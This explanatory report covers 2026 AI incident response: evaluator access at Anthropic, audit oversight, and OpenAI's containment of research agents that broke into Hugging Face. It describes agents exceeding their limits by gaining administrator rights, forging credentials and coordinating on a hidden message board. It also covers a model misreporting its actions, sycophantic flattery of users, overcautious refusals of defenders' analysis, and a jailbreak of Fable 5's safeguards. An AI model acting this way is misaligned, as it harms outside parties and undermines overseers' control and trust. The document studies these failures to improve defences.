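On September 9, Anthropic published its assessment of its models' four break-ins and announced an agreement with METR. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting evaluators work inside the company. The negotiations were apparently difficult. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It also reported that Anthropic had since become more open.

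On October 14 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

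Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This is an improvement on the OpenAI terms, which let OpenAI redact anything non-public.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier while it reviews a chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights afterwards.

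UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says. Krell's employer sells security services, but his point about volume is sound, because three people at OpenAI could not read one week's transcripts without AI help.

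In the comparison with banks, the number of staff matters less than the fact that Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily. Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, with some damage to its reputation, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners, because they are there by law.

### Access without publication

METR published three reviews of Anthropic in the weeks after the October announcement. None of them used the new terms, so they are a poor test of the embedded team, but they show clearly how access and secrecy interact.

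| Work | What METR saw | The company's rights over the text | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI investigation, August 26 | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Could redact any non-public information | Some training details and most verbatim reasoning |
| Anthropic misalignment review, October 20 | The internal version of one risk report | Could veto or redact | None |
| Anthropic research-speed assessment, November 5 | Internal data and interviews over about 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

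The October review had the strictest terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked its publication altogether but redacted nothing. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. The lack of redactions is therefore only weak evidence of openness, since a review based on so little access would contain little to redact.

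By contrast, METR had what it called unprecedented access to internal data for its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

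Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and give competitors a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

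That is a reasonable safety argument, but it also suits a company with commercial secrets. Outsiders cannot tell which motive is behind a redaction without seeing the evidence. An oversight body of the kind Brundage and colleagues want at AAL-3 could read the full version and judge whether each redaction was justified, without publishing anything.

METR's conclusions were still informative. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also found that the public version of the August risk report understated how much development was speeding up, which readers of that version alone could not have discovered.

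McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators. The October terms allow fewer redactions, but they may not prevent a repeat. Anthropic's October update lists information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material, and an assessment of research speed relies on this kind of evidence.

For now the embedded team looks like an AAL-2 arrangement with some features of AAL-3. METR takes no pay from Anthropic and has wide access to its internal systems. But AAL-3 would require authority to examine anything, and METR cannot examine the models' design.

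### Promises and duties

OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

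The pledge leaves the important terms open, so a company that wanted a lenient audit could easily arrange one. As Anthropic describes it, a company might keep its promise by hiring an evaluator who needs permission to publish, because that evaluator can still be external and, in a loose sense, independent.

Four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had already taken part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that they use internally, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. When one evaluator examines four rivals in the same month, it is harder for any of them to pick a favourable reviewer, and readers can compare the companies.

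State legislators have taken up two of the matters that the accord leaves to the companies. Illinois SB 315 concerns a legal duty to undergo audits. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and accept reports of misconduct. Both measures are needed, because without a duty no company has to hire a registered auditor, and without checks on auditors companies can look for the cheapest and most agreeable one.

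Enrolment also falls well short of supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit US public companies. An auditor that could lose its livelihood over a careless report has a reason to resist a client's pressure that being listed on a website does not provide.

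### What a transport investigator can do

Critics of OpenAI's arrangement with METR often cite the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model. The NTSB investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. Congress funds it, and it can investigate without an invitation. Its investigators can enter an accident site, inspect records, test the wreckage, and subpoena documents and witnesses.

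The NTSB has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. These protections did not prevent President Trump from removing the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

The board depends on industry expertise, as METR does. It invites manufacturers and airlines to join an investigation as "parties" because their engineers understand the aircraft best. But the board's own investigator directs the work, lawyers and insurers may not take part, and the parties cannot release information without permission. OpenAI, by contrast, set the dates of its audit and could remove non-public information from the result.

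The difference is clearest in who decides whether to publish trade secrets. The NTSB also has to protect them, but the board may decide to publish one where health and safety require it, usually after giving the company a chance to comment. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic made that decision.

The NTSB issues recommendations but cannot fine anyone or order changes, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. This encourages witnesses to be candid. OpenAI's staff had no such protection when they answered METR's questions, and California sued the company within a few months.

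An investigator with subpoena power would have much less reason than METR to fear deterring companies. But the NTSB, which has this power, commonly takes a year or more to investigate a major accident, whereas METR published four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI. In a year, the models under investigation would be obsolete. A board for AI would need to publish interim findings quickly, and it would need staff who could understand the transcripts. Most people with that skill now work for the companies or for evaluators like METR.

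It would also need rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, so the evidence exists when investigators arrive. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to keep transcripts and checkpoints in a form that agents cannot alter. With that duty and a power like the NTSB's to test wreckage, investigators could have had the research model restored under secure conditions and run it again, which METR could not do.

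## What happens in the first hours and days?

A company's own staff have to stop the breach long before an outside auditor arrives, usually without knowing its cause or how far it has spread. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI both relied on methods that security teams had developed against human intruders. These methods worked well on accounts, servers and network connections, but did not change the model's tendency to look for another way in.

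### The standard procedure

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out the current version of NIST's guide to computer incidents. They sort the work under six headings (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), the first three of which mostly concern preparation. For a single incident, the work runs roughly as follows:

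1. In preparation, the organisation decides who may shut systems down, keeps logs and backups, and writes procedures for the likeliest emergencies.
2. In detection, staff analyse suspicious events and declare an incident if the events meet criteria set beforehand.
3. In containment, they stop the incident from spreading, for example by isolating a machine.
4. In eradication, they remove the intruder's access by deleting malicious software, disabling accounts and fixing every flaw the intruder used.
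5. In recovery, they restore systems from clean copies and check them before putting them back into use.
6. In review, they write down what happened and use it to improve their preparation.

The previous version of the guide, from 2012, assumed that a specialist team would usually finish all this within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues say that recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they want staff to share lessons as soon as they learn them. They also leave out detailed technical instructions because these change too quickly for a fixed document, so a company that runs AI agents has to write its own.

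They also recommend that an organisation give outsiders a way to report that one of its systems is attacking them, and that it take such reports seriously. This recommendation closely fits the July incident. At most companies, such a report would mean that a criminal had taken over one of their machines, but at OpenAI it would have meant that a test was still running.

### Stopping harm and preserving evidence

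Responders can limit the damage by cutting an intruder off quickly, but they then lose the chance to see what the intruder wants and where else the intruder has been. Cleaning up also destroys evidence, because wiping a machine erases its disk and shutting down a program usually discards whatever it held in memory.

Nelson and colleagues tell responders to weigh a quick recovery against a thorough investigation, but do not say which should generally come first. They note that some organisations divert an attacker into a sandbox to watch them. They call this delay potentially dangerous because the attacker may break into something else, and they want responders to consult the legal department first.

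Responders should also be able to show where each piece of evidence came from and that nobody has altered it. If a prosecution is possible, this may require a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. Most incidents never reach a court, so the guide does not require one for every incident.

When an AI developer stops its own agent, it still has the transcript, including the agent's reasoning up to that moment. As long as agents cannot alter the transcripts, stopping a run at once loses little evidence, so wanting to learn more is a poor reason to let it continue. The decision is harder for a security team facing a human attacker, because disconnecting the attacker means losing sight of their plans.

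The victim of an AI agent has no transcripts of the agent's actions and faces the usual dilemma between stopping the harm quickly and preserving evidence. A developer faces the same dilemma when its agents have left files on other people's systems. OpenAI's agents had stored files on an outside platform where anyone could read them. Deleting the files immediately would have stopped the exposure fastest, but OpenAI arranged to preserve them first. They contained the credentials that linked its investigation to Hugging Face's.

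### Hugging Face cuts the agents off

The last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct happened at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after its security team had cut the agents' network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze.

Cutting the connection would not have been enough by itself, because anyone who still held working credentials could have come back by another route. By then the agents had collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, internal messaging and virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved outside machines join the company's internal network. They had also enrolled an outside machine in the VPN.

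Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what software could run in its clusters (groups of machines managed together). It also checked its published software packages for tampering and found none. Outside forensic specialists joined the investigation, and the company reported the attack to law enforcement.

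Some of the best evidence was on a machine that Hugging Face did not own. The agents had used another company's test application, hosted on the cloud platform Modal, as a base for the attack. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from that base. They matched the logs with Hugging Face's own records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to the company's account, reproduced by Schneier. The true total could be higher because the figure includes only actions they could recover.

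Few security teams could read that many actions by hand in a reasonable time, especially as the agents had encrypted many of their payloads. Hugging Face used AI agents to work through the records and says they did in hours what would normally take days. It had first sent the material to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and says they refused a large part of the work.

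Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. It now advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns security teams not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. After the July analysis, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, which may help in future incidents.

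### Early disclosures

Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16, three days after the last recorded action. It did not yet know whether the agents had reached customers' data, but it advised users to replace their access tokens. By July 27, it had concluded that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

When companies publish early, some of what they say will turn out to be incomplete or misleading. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI (2026) explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. Hugging Face also amended its technical timeline to clarify that the agents had broken into a customer's application on Modal, not Modal itself. These corrections were worthwhile, but users could not have protected their accounts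 on July 16 if Hugging Face had waited until its findings were complete.

### OpenAI's first clean-up

OpenAI had already carried out one clean-up before its agents reached Hugging Face. On July 5, after the Artifactory package server went down, responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a replacement running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used.

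This was quick and orderly by ordinary standards, and some of the repairs held for a time. OpenAI records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server on July 6. But agents found another route less than two days after the rebuild.

Rebuilding the server erased the message board but not what the model had learned from using it. The agents that created the second board came from the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. A human intruder would also remember old methods after a clean-up, but a company would normally keep that person out. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations with the model the next day, July 7.

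Nelson and colleagues advise responders to look for signs of an intruder well beyond the machines they know about, because a superficial search can leave an ongoing incident undetected. They also recommend fixing the root causes before a system returns to use. OpenAI closed the route to administrator rights, but it restarted the tests without understanding why its agents had sought those rights or what they had been communicating to each other.

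IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, one of the security advisory firm's experts. He says that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and that its failure to add monitoring afterwards was "nothing short of negligence". A court would have to decide whether it was negligent in the legal sense, but his practical point is sound, because OpenAI could have watched the new server more closely without first understanding the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have" prompted an earlier response, whereas the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

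### OpenAI's second clean-up

The response that began on July 19 was much broader. That day, OpenAI started shutting down ExploitGym runs and, according to Willison, revoking affected credentials. In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods that agents had created. A pod is a group of programs that a cluster runs as a unit, and one with enough privileges can control the machine it runs on. Responders also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

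OpenAI then reimaged the machines it knew to be compromised, wiping them and reinstalling the software. It also started to rebuild the whole affected cluster, along with its database and storage. Rebuilding is slower than repairing individual faults, but it is safer when an intruder has had administrator rights, because responders can't be sure they have found everything the intruder changed.

To stop anyone from starting the test again, OpenAI also changed ExploitGym on July 20 so that it would fail if launched, and removed it from the list of available evaluations that day. At first, it denied all outbound network access to the research containers in which agents worked. It deleted private links to the service that fetched web pages for agents, and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, which direct incoming traffic. Agents had made some of these, which might have exposed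 part of OpenAI's internal systems. The company first blocked the containers' access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

Earlier agents had left behind some of the most dangerous material. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found a protected signing key, the means of unlocking it, and code for forging credentials in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read. The agents used these to make themselves administrators. A clean-up that removed only the first model's accounts would not have stopped them, because they did not need those accounts.

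OpenAI contacted the outside parties as it identified them. In its July 28 update, OpenAI reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

Most of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The company says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers. The review by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the response.

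### What carries over from ordinary incidents

| Task | With a human intruder | With the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the activity | Cut the intruder's connection | End the runs and block new ones |
| Secure credentials | Replace any the intruder may have read | The same |
| Clean the servers | Wipe and rebuild them | The same, and remove notes and tools that other agents could find |
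| Fix the weakness | Patch the software | Patch the software, though no patch removes the habit of looking for flaws |
| Find what else is affected | Search other machines and accounts | Also trace checkpoints and derivative models |
| Keep evidence | Copy disks, memory and logs | Also keep transcripts and the model itself |

The familiar methods worked well on the infrastructure in both clean-ups. Even a very capable agent can't use a revoked credential. SANS Internet Storm Center argues that the attacker in July used known moves and was new only in its speed and independence. This fairly describes what Hugging Face faced, but it leaves out the developer's problem.

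A software patch removes a flaw from every machine that installs it, but a model's tendency to search for flaws is spread across its weights, and nobody knows how to find and delete the part responsible. Responders can only restrict the model, stop running it, or leave the tendency to be addressed in later training. They also have to find the other models that may share it, including little-used checkpoints like the one OpenAI at first overlooked.

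The number of agents also changes how containment works. Roughly 1,200 agents took part in the July activity and shared what they found. Stopping an agent that had found credentials would have achieved little once it had posted them on the board. Responders therefore had to shut down the board as well as the agents, which is why the 311 repositories mattered. They also would not have had time to judge each run separately. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt every run of a given test, type of agent or type of workload across the company.

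### OpenAI's revised rules

When OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor flags misconduct, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment, and they are expected to pause it unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. But the two periods add up to an hour, which is a long time for agents like these. On June 26 they obtained administrator rights on Artifactory and created a second administrator account 22 minutes later. On July 11 an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and the resulting credentials were on the message board by 05:04. Even if the monitor had raised its first alert at the upload, staff could have followed the rule exactly and still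 lost the credentials.

But they would probably have prevented most of the later damage. Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 that day, more than 11 hours after the upload. An hour's delay is acceptable if the monitor detects an early step in a long attack, but much less so if it detects nothing until the last step.

OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people paged do not respond promptly, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Ordinary security teams already automate some containment. Nelson and colleagues suggest, for instance, that software could halt an infected container without waiting for a person, provided that staff can also act manually. Halting an evaluation by mistake wastes computing time, but that is usually a minor loss compared with a break-in at another company.

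The other parts of the procedure were less complete when OpenAI described them on August 26. The company was still developing its severity levels, which will set out what behaviour staff must escalate and how to respond at each level. Its examples of such behaviour include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between separate runs. OpenAI's staff had seen both by June 27, so clear triggers would have removed much of the uncertainty that day.

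OpenAI also promised to settle who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or restart the work, but it did not say who that would be. Nelson and colleagues treat assigning these decisions as basic preparation, and want an incident policy to state which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. Somebody outside the team doing the work should approve a restart, because a team waiting for test results has an obvious interest in resuming quickly.

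### Guidance written for AI incidents

The US government's main contribution is CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which explains how companies can voluntarily report AI-related incidents and flaws, and what the agency does with the reports. Staff first sort a report by urgency, then add related information, analyse it and bring in other organisations if necessary. *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, by the US law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the playbook also covers legal protections for companies that share information. For example, sharing does not waive legal privilege, which matters to a company whose investigators work for its lawyers.

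A scheme like this might have helped in July. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server, and OpenAI had known since July 5 that someone had taken over that server. If both companies had reported these facts to the same agency, an analyst could have connected them, perhaps before July 20. But OpenAI would have had to voluntarily report a compromise of its own systems when it knew of no outside victim, and companies have little reason to do that.

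The playbook is about sharing information, so it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to stop an agent. CoSAI, the industry group that recommends signing models, has published a more technical framework for responding to AI incidents. It adapts the usual response steps to threats such as poisoned training data and malicious prompts. These are mainly attacks on AI systems, so the framework suits incidents like Grok's altered prompt or a poisoned model better than those in which a developer's own agents attack someone else.

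IANS comes closer to addressing the July problem, though it offers a short list of recommendations and not a full procedure. It advises companies to define when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, with possible thresholds such as scanning, unauthorised use of credentials and attempts to bypass controls. Crossing a threshold should trigger a planned response that isolates the agent, and staff should investigate before restoring its access. IANS also recommends comparing records across runs, because activity that looks harmless in one run may look suspicious alongside the others. On OpenAI's message board, for example, few people would worry about a single note asking for a missing file.

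Jessica Hebenstreit, another of the firm's experts, criticises OpenAI for telling defenders to learn from the incident without saying what they should do. She thinks OpenAI should have set up and funded a public working group on the subject. OpenAI's report contains a long list of its own changes, which other developers could copy, but few would help a company in Hugging Face's position.

### What anyone has tried in practice

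CISA has run two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. A CISA press release describes the first as a four-hour simulation of an incident in an AI-enabled system. Both exercises focused on how companies and governments would work together, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, and the agency used the lessons in its playbook. The exercises are useful practice in knowing whom to call, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer could halt hundreds of its own agents in time.

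The July incident tested more than either exercise did, because both companies replaced credentials, rebuilt machines and closed network routes under real pressure. Hugging Face learned that the analysis tools it had chosen would not work, and OpenAI learned that a repaired server could fail again within two days.

OpenAI has tested its new rules more narrowly, because its retrospective check of its monitor covered only the alarm and not how staff would respond. A better test would be an unannounced weekend drill in which staff receive a realistic alert about an expensive training run and someone times how long they take to stop the run.

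## When is a model rolled back, restricted or withdrawn?

A developer's choice of remedy depends mainly on where the fault lies and whether it has an earlier version it trusts. When an update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had such a version and restored it in about a day. In July 2026, OpenAI apparently had no version of its research model that it trusted, and it blocked access to the whole model family.

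### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Where the fault lies | Usual remedy | Speed | Cost to users | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or settings | Restore the last approved version | Minutes to hours | Very small | Compare the live text with the approved text, then repeat the questions that went wrong |
| Surrounding software | Patch it, rebuild it or add a filter | Hours to weeks | Interruptions, or more refusals of harmless requests | Attack the repaired system |
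| Weights | Return to an earlier checkpoint, or restrict or withdraw the model if none is sound | About a day if a sound version is ready | Loss of recent improvements, or of the model | Repeat the tests that exposed the fault and watch real use |
| Training data | Correct the data and train again from a point before the model saw it | Weeks or longer | A delayed release | Compare the old and new models on the same prompts |
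| The developer's procedures | Change the rules, and pause work until they are in force | Days to write, months to prove | Mostly delay | Unannounced drills and outside audits |

These times are approximate, and one incident can fall under several rows of the table. The July intrusion involved faults in the weights, the package server, the training tasks and the response to early alerts, and repairing only one would have left the others in place.

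A remedy may change nothing if it targets the wrong part of the system. xAI said an altered prompt caused Grok's "white genocide" answers, so restoring older weights while keeping that prompt would probably have led to similar answers. The opposite mistake, changing the prompt when the problem is in the weights, is harder to spot because a new instruction can suppress the bad behaviour. The model then looks repaired until someone runs it without the instruction.

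The quickest remedies are also the easiest to check. An auditor can compare a live prompt with the approved text in a moment, but needs many tests to show that a model no longer has an unwanted behavior.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI itself approved a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, and nobody tampered with the model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of why the company approved the update.

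OpenAI began releasing the new version on April 24 and finished the next day. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company treated this as a safety problem because many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

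OpenAI's automated tests mostly gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. It was a poor check for sycophancy because the measures in OpenAI's trials include thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to score well on those.

The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were not looking for sycophancy and several were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI relied on its favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

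Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old model back first, overnight, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

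The rollback took only about one of the five days that the faulty version was in use. A sycophancy test before release would have shortened that period far more than a faster rollback. OpenAI promised to add such a test and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release even when the measurements looked good.

A rollback also removes the new version's improvements and restores the old version's faults. Users lost the update's intended benefits along with the flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and the company described the restored model only as more balanced. Rolling back still suited the problem, because one identifiable update had made the model much worse and the previous version had already been in public use.

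### When the earlier version is no better

None of those conditions clearly held for the research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model. In one of those runs, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

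When a model's misbehavior increases gradually, there is no obvious day on which it went wrong. An early checkpoint might cheat less often but would probably still cheat, and it would lack abilities the model gained later. OpenAI's published graph of infrastructure probing covers only part of one run, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was ever a period without probing.

OpenAI could test its older checkpoints one by one. But each would need many of the long, difficult runs in which the agents behaved worst, and passing them would not rule out a rare fault.

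Switching to a different model might not have helped either. The agents that used leftover keys to make themselves administrators at OpenAI on July 19 ran on another internal model, from the same family as Astra, the company's next flagship. That model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The keys made this easier, so the incident does not prove that the model would have gone as far without them, but it does show that the model would use what it found.

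Poisoned training data and undiscovered software flaws cause the same difficulty, as OpenAI found when agents got through its rebuilt package server.

### Restricting a model from outside

If a developer has no sound version to restore, it can limit what the faulty one can do. OpenAI's main evidence for this is the hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure it measured when it replaced the short, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models with its production harness and system prompt.

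The effect is large, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested. Its technical report attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, its coding product, in another. An outside auditor would need to know which model and which harness were used to repeat the test.

A hundredfold reduction can also leave a serious risk. If 200 of every 1,000 agents would attack infrastructure under a bare prompt, two would still do so under the production prompt. The other agents under that prompt would presumably be less inclined to join in, but in July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

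The restriction doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs them without the harness and prompt gets the original tendency back. OpenAI's staff ran the models that way in July to measure their full abilities, and anyone who stole the weights would run them that way too.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's products Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected organisations that use it for defensive security. An auditor who examined only the weights could not tell customers how safe either product was.

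Restrictions are a good way to keep a useful model in service while its developer works on the cause of the breach, but they are much less convincing as the only safeguard on a model that staff will keep running in other settings.

### Locking away the research model

After the July intrusion, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company fairly soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

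OpenAI went further with the research model itself. By July 23 it had reports that every job using that family of models had shut down, and it had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives.

If every job had ended by July 23, there should have been little left to stop when the second order came two days later. Perhaps that order was meant for derivatives, or perhaps some of the earlier reports were wrong. An auditor would want the job records for those two days.

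On July 28 OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. It did not shut down a checkpoint it had overlooked until the next day. It called that checkpoint "low-traffic", which suggests that somebody was still using it. The July 28 statement may have been accurate about the main model, but a reader would reasonably have taken it to mean that the shutdown was complete.

OpenAI also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find in their original locations and began replacing the keys that protected them. Replacing the keys was a sensible precaution because agents had read hundreds of secrets from the company's cloud storage on July 19.

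OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the intrusion, very differently and was still selling it in late August. The company says this is because the July agents ran without the filters and other safeguards that customers' versions have. Sol's agents also did less, though one ran code on a Hugging Face production machine and others copied private evaluation data.

The decision is defensible, but it depends heavily on the safeguards working as well as the preliminary tests suggest. Disruption to users probably mattered too. Withdrawing the research model inconvenienced no customers because only a few of OpenAI's own staff used it, while withdrawing Sol would have affected everyone who relied on it.

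### Suspensions, shelved releases and pauses

| What stopped in 2026 | Reason | Duration | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to Claude Fable 5 | US export controls, after a report of a way around its safeguards | June 12 to July 1 | Restored, with a new filter |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face intrusion, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Ended |
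| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days from September 20 | Resumed on October 1 |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions | From late September | Shelved, though OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model |

Anthropic suspended **Claude Fable 5** because of US export controls, not because the model had misbehaved. Three days after its release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, whether they were inside or outside the country. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

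The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic was assessing its own product and had an obvious interest in getting it back on sale, but the comparison is specific enough that others could repeat it with publicly available models.

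The suspension shows how fast a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on servers it controls. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. One request succeeded just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time, and the next, a minute later, returned an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. Nobody can withdraw a model this way if its weights are free to download, because the copies are on other people's machines.

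The repair took much longer than the withdrawal. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which remains a small inconvenience for users.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that it wrote better than the current GPT-6 Astra and could handle complicated jobs alone. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without checking with them, even when that meant using outside services in risky ways.

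Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She said OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when a task gets difficult, but that the same persistence can lead it to exceed its limits.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o because users liked it, although the company's testers had doubts. Seventeen months later it held back a more capable model because of the model's behavior, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o episode. This is better evidence of a changed procedure than any policy document, but it is only one decision, made when regulators and senators were already paying close attention to OpenAI.

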